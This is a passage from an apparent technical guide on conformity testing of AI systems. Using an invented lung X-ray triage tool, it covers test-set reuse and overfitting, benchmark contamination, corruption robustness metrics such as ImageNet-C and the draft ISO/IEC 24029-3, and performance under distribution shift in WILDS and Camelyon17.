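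A provider that stops at the first pass has a simpler problem. The only route to a twentieth attempt is 19 failures, so it can divide the error rate by 20. For the lung tool's 400 cases, this gives:

| Attempts allowed | Cases the tool must find | Chance that a tool with a true sensitivity of 0.90 passes on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 354 | 86% |
| 3 | 358 | 67% |
| 20 | 362 | 41% |

This is probably the most useful method for a conformity test because it works with a few hundred cases and an assessor can check it in minutes. It requires the provider to fix the number of attempts in advance and to learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed.

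### Rebuilt test sets

If adaptive overfitting were common, it should show up in the most heavily used public test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for it in CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). Researchers had been competing on both for about a decade. Recht and colleagues followed the original instructions as closely as they could to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then ran old and new models on them.

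Every model did worse, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the rankings barely changed. That model went from first to third, while AlexNet, a much older network, stayed 64th. The relationship between old and new scores was close to a straight line:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

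The slopes are the best evidence against overfitting. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. Overfitting should have made the gains smaller on new images, because later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets.

Recht and colleagues attribute a drop in accuracy on a new test set to some combination of adaptation to the old test set, a difference between the old and new populations, and chance. Chance accounts for about one point either way on 10,000 images. They attribute most of the rest to the new images being slightly harder. For ImageNet, they paid online workers to select the images that showed a given object, and recorded the share of workers who selected each image. When they built a new test set from the images workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original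 test set. It was 11.8 points lower when they chose images to match the original selection rates. All the images had correct labels and came from the same website.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in that matching. With only about ten workers per image, some hard images got a high selection rate by luck and entered the new set as if they were easy. When they asked 40 workers about each image, the average selection rate was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

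None of this rules out overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a provider whose tool drops from 90% to 85% on a new test set shouldn't assume that the tool overfitted the old one. The radiologists may have labelled smaller collapses this time. The provider can check by scoring both sets with an earlier version that nobody tuned on the old one. If that version also drops by five points, the new cases are probably harder.

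### Competitions, large and small

Kaggle, a website that hosts competitions to build the most accurate model, provides a cleaner experiment. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition, while the private scores, which determine the winner, stay hidden until the end. Because the split is random, a large gap between the two scores suggests overfitting rather than a change of population.

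In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 of these competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They found little overfitting, even in a competition with 35,247 submissions. The two scores diverged more among the top 10% of submissions, but typically by less than one percentage point of accuracy.

One possible reason is that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats their best one are in effect following the Ladder, as Blum and Hardt point out. Another is that models resemble each other, as the correlated versions of the lung tool do. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found, both in theory and in experiments, that this similarity makes an image test set last longer.

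The provider can't safely apply this reassuring result to a test set of 400 cases. Most of the large gaps that Roelofs and colleagues found were in competitions with small test sets. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples to protect against adaptive overfitting. The lung tool's provider would have to X-ray about 100,000 patients to find that many collapsed lungs.

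Medical competitions are often small, and their results look worse. *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* describes one in which the team that ranked first on the public ranking, with an AUROC of 1.0, came last on the private data, with 0.52. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* reports that a participant in a lung cancer competition used the scores alone to work out the diagnosis of all 198 patients in the public test set. This was possible because the score depended on the exact probability submitted for each patient, and the website showed it to five digits.

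Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, compared public and private scores in eight medical competitions. In one, which asked participants to outline collapsed lungs on images, scores fell from the public to the private data by more than the winner's lead over a model at the edge of the top 10%. They call this overfitting, but say that such a shift can also come from differences between the two data sets.

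### Pretrained models and public test items

Many providers now start from a model that another company has pretrained on a huge collection of text or images. If that collection contained the test items, a problem researchers call contamination, the test set was worn out before the provider used it.

An early check was to write new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of school maths problems written to match the popular public set GSM8K. Some model families did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. The method is still sound, though those models are long out of date.

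*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measures this effect directly, using dozens of language models trained on data with different numbers of added copies of MATH, a public test of competition problems. Scores improved sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models benefited more. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, cites experiments in which even altered versions of test items raised scores almost as much as clean, relevant training data.

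Detecting contamination from the outside is much harder. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three detection methods on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60%. In their first experiment, the models had trained on exactly half of the data sets tested, so guessing would be right half the time:

| Method | How it works | Correct answers |
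|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares how familiar the model finds the suspect data and similar data it has never seen | 28 of 32 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Does the same, but generates the comparison data artificially | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | Checks whether the model becomes less confident after seeing other examples from the same data set | 16 of 32 |

CoDeC flagged every case as contaminated, so it was right in only half of them. The first method did well, but it needs comparison data that closely resemble the suspect data and that the model has certainly never seen. Differences between the two sets can lead it to report contamination wrongly. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still the most reliable evidence.

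*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) points out that contamination is hardest to study in closed models, whose developers do not disclose their training data. Later training can also erase the signals that detectors rely on. Even if a test set is clean for one model, the next may train on a newer copy of the web that includes it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even test sets with restricted access can reach training data indirectly, for example when one model is trained on another's output.

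For the lung tool, the best protection is to test on unpublished X-rays. If the hospitals took them after the pretrained model's training ended, the X-rays cannot have been in its training data.

### Sealing, logging and replacing test sets

The provider should separate the final test set before development starts, record a hash of every file, and give the only key to someone outside the development team. Developers still need frequent feedback, which should come from validation data. If they have already used results from the earlier set of 2,000 X-rays, that set can serve as validation data while the 400 new cases stay sealed.

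Every run on the sealed set goes into a log, with the date, the version of the tool, the person who asked for the run, and everything the developers learned from it. A run that crashed halfway counts if anybody saw a partial score. Without the log, an assessor cannot distinguish a pass on the first attempt from the luckiest of 20 attempts. The computer that holds the data should keep its own access records, because developers can easily leave entries out of a log they write by hand.

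The test plan should fix the number of runs and set the stricter pass marks that extra attempts require. After a failure, developers should be free to look at the missed images, which may show what is wrong with the tool. But individual errors reveal far more than a pass or fail result, so once developers have looked at them, the set becomes development data and the next conformity test needs images from new patients.

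Since a fresh set of 400 cases takes eight months to collect, a provider that expects to update its tool should keep collecting cases after the first test and move each used set into development when the next one is ready. It should also run the current version on both the old and new sets. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the new version or from harder cases.

An outside organisation, such as a hospital or a testing laboratory, can hold the sealed set and run the tool on its own computers. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* suggests that competition organisers should have participants submit their models to a secure environment when patient data cannot be released. This makes it much harder for providers to look at the test data, but they can still overfit to it if the outside organisation returns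 a precise score every time they ask. The set also wears out faster if many companies use it and discuss their results.

### What a public benchmark score is worth

A score on a public benchmark is at best supporting evidence in a conformity file. Anyone could have tuned a model on the benchmark, a model's pretraining data may have included the answers, and the benchmark's images rarely come from the population the system is intended for.

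Recht and colleagues' results suggest that the order of models on a benchmark is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. A provider can reasonably cite a benchmark to explain why it chose one pretrained model over another, as long as contamination hasn't favoured one of them. For that purpose, the file should give the dates when the benchmark became public and when the model's training data end. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, recommends recording the time between these dates, along with the access that any contamination check required and its rate of false alarms. If the benchmark came out first and nobody can say what the model trained on, an assessor should give the score very little weight.

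## Testing on corrupted inputs

A sealed set of good X-rays doesn't show how the lung tool performs on poor ones. Hospitals also produce noisy, blurred and badly framed X-rays, and the set may contain too few of these to measure the tool's performance on them. A corruption test damages the same images by a known amount, so any change in the score comes from the damage and not from different patients.

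### ImageNet-C

Many corruption tests for image classifiers follow the design of Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation images of ImageNet and altered them in 15 ways:

- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse)
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness)
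- digital changes (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression)

Each type of corruption has five severities, from barely noticeable to almost unreadable, so the benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 75 corrupted versions of every image. It measures a model's average accuracy across these changes, whereas an attacker looks for the worst change for one particular model.

Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across types. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of a baseline, AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let E(s,c) be the model's error rate at severity s of corruption c, and B(s,c) the baseline's. The corruption error is

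CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ B(s,c),

where s runs from 1 to 5. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, and a model that does exactly as well as AlexNet scores 100%. A relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [B(s,c) − B(clean)].

A network can do better than AlexNet on one measure and worse on the other. ResNet-50, a newer network, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE was 76.7%, but its relative mCE was 105.0%. It made fewer mistakes on damaged images because it made fewer mistakes in general, but it lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet when images were damaged. Some larger networks did better on both measures, such as ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

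Newer models have surpassed those results. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6 for the image model of that name and 24.1 for its predecessor, where lower is better. ResNet-50 misclassified about 61% of the corrupted images on average, so DINOv3 is far ahead of it whether the score is an mCE or a plain error rate. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared 58 models and found that ImageNet-C scores had levelled off, so the benchmark no longer separates strong models well.

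### What the average hides

Suppose the lung tool's provider adds noise at five severities to the X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, and the tool misses 12%, 15%, 20%, 28% and 40% of the collapsed lungs. (All figures for the tool are invented.) These rates sum to 115, and those of the provider's baseline, an older tool, sum to 160. The corruption error is therefore 115/160, or 71.9%.

The lung tool also misses fewer cases on clean images, 10% compared with 20% for the older tool. The relative corruption error is therefore (115 − 50)/(160 − 100), or 108%, so noise raises the lung tool's miss rate slightly more than the older tool's.

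The average also hides where the errors occur. These three tools all have the same corruption error:

| | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung tool | 12% | 15% | 20% | 28% | 40% | 71.9% |
| Tool B | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 71.9% |
| Tool C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 71.9% |

Tool B misses too many cases even in slightly noisy images. Tool C is excellent except under extreme noise, where it is useless. A hospital could accept tool C if extreme noise were rare and somebody noticed it, but the score of 71.9% does not show that the tool fails only under extreme noise.

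The corruption error also depends on the baseline. If the old tool were worse, with miss rates that sum to 230, the corruption error would drop to 50% even though the lung tool hadn't changed. This isn't a problem when researchers rank many networks against the same baseline, but a provider that chooses its own baseline can choose a weak one that makes its tool look better.

Comparing a model's corruption errors for two types of damage can mislead, because each is the model's error rate divided by AlexNet's for that type. ResNet-50's corruption error was lower for Gaussian noise (80%) than for elastic stretching (85%), but it got more of the noisy images wrong, about 71% compared with 55% of the stretched ones. AlexNet's error rates were 88.6% under noise and 64.6% under stretching.

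*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text on 49 types of corruption. It ranks the models by mean corruption error (mCE), but judges the risk of deploying them by the largest drop in performance and the rate of severe failures. A conformity file needs these two risk measures, along with the plain error rate for each type and severity of corruption.

### The draft ISO standard

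The closest thing to official instructions for such a test is ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The International Organization for Standardization circulated the draft, dated 8 December 2025, for comment as a Draft International Standard, a late stage at which the text can still change (ISO, 2025). Earlier parts of the series give an overview and cover formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Part 3 covers only neural networks, so a provider could borrow its methods to test decision trees, but those are outside its scope.

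Under the draft, a provider documents the conditions the system is meant for and the disturbances it should withstand. The provider sets thresholds before the assessment and justifies them. It then tests the system against each disturbance separately where possible, and against meaningful combinations.

The draft describes several ways to measure robustness, and two of them suit a corruption test. The provider can measure performance with and without the disturbance and compare the drop with the threshold, or it can count how many individual inputs pass a test, such as "the answer stays the same". The second method often uses minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the disturbance, such as a clean X-ray and a noisy copy of it. The draft recommends using the results of some of the more mathematical methods, such as measuring the curvature of a network's outputs, only to compare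 models, not as proof that a model is robust.

The draft sets no numerical thresholds, which must come from the task and its risks. It adds that providers who move a network to lower-precision hardware should verify that the network still meets the thresholds, which they could easily forget to do.

Following an ISO standard doesn't by itself create a legal presumption that a product meets the AI Act, because only harmonised European standards do that. AESIA expects the main harmonised standard for accuracy and robustness to be prEN 18229-2, which was still in development when the agency revised its guide in December 2025.

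### From the risk analysis to a list of faults

Corruptions such as snow and frosted glass are irrelevant to a chest X-ray. The provider should start from its risk analysis and ask radiographers what can degrade an image before it reaches the screen. Tamponi and colleagues give scanner model, patient size and radiation dose as examples for CT scans. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach in research, with a tool that selects corruptions for a particular field instead of using the same list for every field.

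For the lung tool, the provider settles on four faults:

| Fault | Simulated change | Where the severities come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose | Added noise | Exposure values stored with each image | Detectors differ in how they produce noise |
| Movement | Blur in one direction | Exposure times and breathing speed | The heart and diaphragm move more than the ribs |
| Poor positioning | Rotated, shifted or cropped image | Angles and missing areas in routine images | Turning an image is not the same as turning a patient |
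| Compression | The hospitals' own compression software | Settings in use | Very few, since the change is real |

The weakness in the positioning row is serious because rotating a flat image can't reproduce how the shadows of the ribs and heart change when a patient turns. The simulation tests only crooked framing, so the provider needs real X-rays to test performance on turned patients.

Blur from movement is easier to quantify. If part of the chest moves at 30 millimetres per second during a 20-millisecond exposure, it travels 0.6 millimetres. On a detector with pixels 0.15 millimetres wide, that is a blur of four pixels.

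The order of the changes matters when the provider combines them. Movement blurs the X-rays before they reach the detector, noise arises in the detector, and compression comes last. A program that adds the noise before the blur would smooth the noise away and make the test too easy. Saving the files can also alter the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich stored ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every noisy image also has slight compression damage.

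### Setting severities from measurements

The five severity levels in ImageNet-C cover a wide range, but they don't reflect how often each severity occurs in practice. A provider can use its own records to set levels that do. Suppose the log of 5,000 routine X-rays from the three hospitals includes the dose for each image. The provider could set the first four levels at the doses that 25%, 10%, 5% and 1% of images fall below, and the fifth at the lowest dose in the log. In this example, these are 80%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 20% of the usual dose.

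Physics then determines most of the noise. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the actual count varies with a standard deviation of √N, so the noise is 1/√N of the signal and doubles when the dose falls to a quarter. To simulate a fraction k of the dose, the provider multiplies the image by k and adds random noise with variance

k(1 − k)N.

The multiplied image has a variance of only k²N, while a real image at that dose would have kN, and the added noise makes up the difference. For a pixel with 10,000 photons and k = 0.45, multiplying gives a signal of 4,500 with a variance of 2,025. Adding noise with a variance of 2,475 brings the total variance to 4,500, matching a real image.

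This works on raw detector data. Hospital archives often keep only processed images, in which software has already adjusted the contrast and suppressed some noise, and noise added afterwards doesn't go through that processing. The log also lacks the worst images, because radiographers delete and repeat them. If the hospitals send images to the tool before anyone checks them, the provider needs the deleted ones too.

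Severities based on real frequencies make the results much easier to interpret. Three quarters of images have a dose above the first level, where the tool misses at most 12% of cases, provided that misses increase steadily with noise. Another 15% lie between the first and second levels, 5% between the second and third, 4% between the third and fourth, and 1% below that. Using the worse miss rate for each band gives

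0.75 × 12% + 0.15 × 15% + 0.05 × 20% + 0.04 × 28% + 0.01 × 40% = 13.8%.

The plain average of the five severities, 23%, would badly overstate the problem at these hospitals. The calculation does assume that patients with a collapsed lung get the same mix of doses as other patients, but in an intensive care unit the mix could be much worse.

### Whether the labels remain true

A corruption test reuses the original labels, so the corruption must not change the right answer. Severe corruption may change it. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object the model is supposed to recognise.

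A small lung collapse may appear only as a thin line near the edge of the chest, and heavy noise or a careless crop can remove it. The patient still has a collapsed lung, but nobody could tell from the image. A test that counts the undetected collapse as a miss measures the limits of the image as much as the quality of the tool.

The provider can check by asking radiologists to read a mix of damaged and clean images they haven't seen before. If the radiologists still find nearly all the collapses at severity 3 but only half at severity 5, the old labels are a fair standard at severity 3 and a poor one at severity 5. Li and colleagues collected a similar human reference for their benchmark, with 19 people and 11,400 trials. A few hundred readings by two or three radiologists would be enough to find the severity at which the labels stop being reliable.

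The unreadable images should stay in the file, because the tool will still receive some. When it does, it should report that it can't read the image. Under the draft ISO standard, a system may achieve robustness by handing over to a person, in which case the test measures how reliably the system detects the bad input. Since the lung tool only sorts a queue, it could move unreadable images to the front.

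### The largest permitted fall

The provider expects a sensitivity of 0.90 on clean images and has a pass mark of 0.85, so a five-point fall would bring the tool down to the pass mark if it affected every patient. The provider therefore permits a fall of at most five points at severities 1 to 3. At severities 4 and 5, which represent fewer than one image in 20, it requires the tool to recognise unreadable images. Permitting a larger fall for rare faults would place nearly all the risk on the few patients with bad images, who are often the sickest, even though the average would barely change.

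The test uses the 400 cases from the conformity test, of which the tool finds 360 in their clean versions:

| Sensitivity | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 88% | 85% | 80% | 72% | 60% |
| Movement | 90% | 89% | 88% | 85% | 79% |
| Poor positioning | 89% | 88% | 86% | 81% | 70% |
| Compression | 90% | 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% |

To allow for chance, the provider requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the fall to stay below five points. Because each case appears twice, clean and damaged, it can use a paired calculation. Let b be the number of cases that the tool finds only in the clean version, c the number it finds only in the damaged version, and n the number of cases. Then

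fall = (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

At the first severity level of low dose, the tool gets 12 cases wrong that it got right on the original inputs, and 4 right that it got wrong. The net fall is 8/400, or 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.0 point. The interval therefore runs from about 0 to 4 points, and the tool passes. If the original and corrupted inputs had come from two separate groups of 400 patients, the standard error would have been 2.2 points, and the tool would have failed with the same fall.

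The tool fails the low-dose test at severities 2 and 3. The result for positioning at severity 3 is less clear, because the measured fall is 4.0 points (20 cases lost and 4 gained) but the interval extends to 6.4. The draft ISO standard compares only the measured fall with the threshold, so the tool would pass. The stricter rule is better here because the evidence doesn't exclude a fall of six points.

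The average over the whole table is 84%. Without the compression row it would be 82%, so a provider could raise its average by adding faults that do little harm. The table covers 8,000 damaged images from only 400 patients, so the images don't count as independent cases.

The provider should run the same test on images from healthy patients, because noise might also cause false alarms. It also needs to test a few combinations of corruptions. Bedside X-rays are likely to combine low dose, movement and poor positioning, and a tool that handles each alone may fail when they occur together.

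After the failure at low doses, the provider could retrain the tool with noisy images, or restrict the intended purpose to images above a minimum dose. It could also filter out the noise first, but this can make performance worse. When Hendrycks and Dietterich tried a standard noise filter on ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the filter also removed fine detail from images with other kinds of damage. Whatever the provider changes, it has to rerun every test in the table, not only the row that failed.

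### Text and tables

Text can have faults in its characters, words and sentences, such as typos, substitutions and changes of style. AESIA's example is the system that detects false complaints, which could misclassify a complaint because of a few keywords. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false complaints and changes 5% of the words in each at random, using a general list of Spanish words. It then studies how the system's answers change.

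In a complaint of 200 words, that means ten new words. The test takes little work and may well expose a system that relies on keywords, but random changes can alter the meaning. If one of them replaces "not" or the name of the stolen object, the complaint may no longer make sense and a different answer might be reasonable, so someone should read a sample of the changed complaints. A more realistic version would use typos and synonyms from real complaints, as often as they occur there.

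The provider should count changes from accepting a complaint to dismissing it separately from changes in the other direction, because dismissing a true complaint is the worse error. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers change, which is 4%. If 35 of these are among the 500 true complaints, a few irrelevant words have caused the system to wrongly dismiss 7% of the true complaints.

The draft ISO standard has similar examples. A tester can swap neighbouring letters, or add a random web address to the end of a social media post, and check that the answer stays the same. If a system rates the mood of a text, adding a cheerful phrase shouldn't make the rating much less positive. These tests compare the system only with itself, which avoids the cost of labelling data but leaves accuracy unmeasured. A lung tool that never flagged anything would be perfectly stable, so a provider can't use stability as a substitute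 for accuracy.

The most common fault in tabular data is probably a missing value. AESIA's second example is a system that ranks employees for promotion using several sources, any of which may fail to deliver data. Employees with incomplete records could then lose out. AESIA proposes that the system alert staff to records with less information than average, and that it produce a second ranking with estimates in place of the missing data.

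To test this, the provider can take complete records, delete one, two or four entries, and count how many candidates drop out of the top 50. The deletions should match the gaps in real records. If a company recently bought another firm, for example, everyone from that firm may lack the same three entries. Deleting entries at random would spread the harm across all employees and hide it. Other faults worth simulating are monthly salaries in a column of annual ones and values that are a year out of date.

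### Training for the test

The main objection to corruption tests is that developers can train for them. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. But a model can also benefit from training on changes that resemble the test corruptions.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple image changes. They used a neural network's internal features to measure how closely each combination could imitate each test corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, closer imitation clearly correlated with fewer errors. For example, the training changes did not include motion blur, but overlaying shifted copies of an image looks much like motion blur and improved the results on it.

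They then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions that look unlike the original 15, adjusted so that an ordinary ResNet-50 found both sets about equally hard. Every training method they tested did worse on the new set:

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Gain over ordinary training, old set | Gain, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
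| Patches of noise (Patch Gaussian) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Broad mixture (DeepAugment with AugMix) | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Training with noise lost almost all its benefit, while training with the broad mixture kept more than half. Five models that didn't rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent decline, which suggests that the new set isn't simply harder. The objection therefore holds for narrow training but only partly for broad training.

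*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes training on altered images as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. Models trained on huge collections from the web may not need this training. Li and colleagues searched one such collection and easily found images with the same kinds of noise, blur and compression as ImageNet-C. They designed six stranger distortions, including mosaics and checkerboards of light and dark. Among nine web-trained models, accuracy varied much more on these images (standard deviation about 27%) than on other common tests (about 10%).

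The low scores on the new distortions are weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues deliberately made the hardest level so severe that either people or a standard model scored no better than chance. The best models also matched or beat the best human participants, so some robustness carries over to unfamiliar distortions.

This objection can be answered for a product. The lung tool will be given low-dose images, and if training on noisy images helps it read them, patients benefit. The result supports only the claim that the tool withstands this fault up to this severity, and that claim doesn't depend on whether the skill extends to checkerboards. Studies disagree on the separate question of whether it extends to a new hospital.

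The reply fails if the provider trains and tests with the same simulation. The tool may then learn quirks of the simulated noise, which might be independent from pixel to pixel when real noise is not. Testing on a few dozen real low-dose X-rays would reveal a large gap in accuracy between simulated and real noise. The provider can get these X-rays from the field log, but it needs diagnoses for them.

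It also fails if the provider wants to claim more, such as that the tool copes with the "unexpected situations" in recital 75 of the Act. Mintun and colleagues point out that 15 corruption types are a tiny data set, and recommend keeping some dissimilar types out of development, just as one keeps back test images. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) partly follows this practice. It reports results on the original and the dissimilar corruptions separately, and excludes the noise types in the tests from its training noise.

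The lung tool's provider could ask someone outside the development team to choose three faults and keep them secret, perhaps a dead strip on the detector, the shadow of a necklace and a faint grid pattern. Three faults are too few to support a general claim. But if the tool withstands noise and then fails on all three, the provider should remove the word "robust" from its instructions for use and list the faults the tool can handle.

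## Testing on data from other places, times and populations

When the lung tool is used at a new hospital, the machines, the patients and the doctors' habits all change at once. No simulation reproduces this combination of changes, so the provider needs real X-rays from hospitals, machines or years that were absent from the training data. Researchers have assembled public collections of such data, mainly to compare training methods. The best known is WILDS. A provider can borrow its carefully designed methods for measuring a fall in performance, even if none of the WILDS data suit the provider's product.

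### The ten datasets in WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) takes ten existing datasets from fields such as medicine, ecology and programming, and splits each one to match a problem that specialists face in practice. Every example is labelled with its "domain", such as a hospital, camera or country. In some datasets, none of the test domains appears in the training data, as when the lung tool is used at a fourth hospital. In others, the training data include every test domain but in different proportions, which is called a subpopulation shift. Several datasets combine the two problems. WILDS usually reports the average score for new domains and the worst group's score for subpopulation shifts.

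| Dataset | Task | What changes in the test | Measure | Score without the shift | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photo | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumour in tissue | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | New laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict lab results for molecules | New molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
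| GlobalWheat | Locate heads of wheat | New countries | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Proportions of groups mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellites | Later years, and proportions of regions | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellites | New countries, and urban or rural areas | Worst correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
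| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | New reviewers, and the proportions among them | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete program code | New code repositories, and proportions of word types | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

High average accuracy can hide low accuracy on a particular group. On CivilComments, a model classified 92.2% of all test comments correctly, but only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mentioned religions other than Christianity and Islam. CivilComments groups comments by the demographic groups they mention, not by who wrote them.

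Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make models more robust. These brought little or no improvement except on CivilComments. At the new hospital in Camelyon17, models trained with them scored between 59.5% and 68.4%, all below the 70.3% from ordinary training. A provider therefore can't cite a "robust" training method in place of a test.

### Separating the shift from a harder test

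A model may score low in a new place because its training did not prepare it for that place, or because the task is harder there. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model that detects wheat heads scored 77.1% on new images from the European fields it was trained on and 51.2% on fields elsewhere. But wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are hard for any model to tell apart.

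To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced some of the training images with half of the test images, keeping the training set the same size, and tested on the other half. The model trained on this new set scored 63.3% on fields where the original model scored 49.6%, a gap of only 13.7 points. About half of the apparent fall therefore seems to have come from harder fields.

Ideally, the comparison model would be trained only on data from the new places, but there is rarely enough of it. WILDS trains the model on a mix of data from old and new places where it can. Otherwise, it mostly compares results on the new places with results on held-out data from the old ones, which is reasonable when there are many places and the test ones are chosen at random. The camera photos come from 323 cameras, so the test cameras are unlikely to be much harder as a group, but one can't assume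 this with only three or four hospitals.

Suppose the lung tool finds 90% of cases at the original hospitals and 80% at a new one, while a comparison model also trained on some of the new hospital's X-rays finds 84% there. (All figures for the lung tool are invented.) Then about four of the ten points lost come from unfamiliarity and about six from harder cases. The provider needs this breakdown to decide what to do next, since more training data from similar hospitals would probably recover only the four points. The breakdown doesn't change the result in the conformity file, because the tool on sale still finds only 80% of cases at that hospital, which is below the pass mark of 85%.

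### Camelyon17

Camelyon17 is the closest of the ten datasets to the lung tool. It contains 455,954 small image patches from 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model has to decide whether the centre of each patch contains breast cancer that has spread. Developers train the model on data from three hospitals, use data from a fourth to choose settings, and test it on data from the fifth. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its images looked the most different from the rest.

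Ten training runs of the same network, differing only in the random starting point, had an average accuracy of 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. The ten results at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, although the networks had the same design, data and settings.

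Adding a single slide from the fifth hospital to the training data raised accuracy on its other nine slides from 71.0% to 82.9%. This is good evidence that unfamiliar images, rather than especially difficult tumours, caused much of the fall. Earlier research on similar slides suggests that the hospitals' different tissue stains are the main cause. The scanners differ too. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), the three training hospitals share one type of scanner, while the fourth and fifth each use another. Camelyon17 therefore tests a new hospital and a new scanner together, so its scores can't show how much each contributed to the fall.

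Both figures are less reliable than they look. The 93.2% comes from patches of the same 30 slides that the network trained on, a form of the patient overlap that inflates scores. *PRISM* (2026), a study of pretrained pathology models, has a similar overlap within hospitals and treats its own scores there only as an upper bound. The fifth hospital's 85,054 patches come from ten slides, so the margin of error on the 70.3% accuracy is larger than the roughly 0.3 points it would be if the patches were independent. *PRISM* also notes that the tumour patches at each hospital are concentrated in two or three slides, which provide little evidence of how well the network would detect tumours in the hospital's other patients.

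The baseline network was also trained from scratch, whereas developers now usually start from a pretrained model, which improves accuracy a lot. As early as 2022, Kumar and colleagues adapted pretrained vision models to Camelyon17 and reached accuracies above 90% at the fifth hospital, so the 70.3% should not be used to estimate the accuracy of current products.

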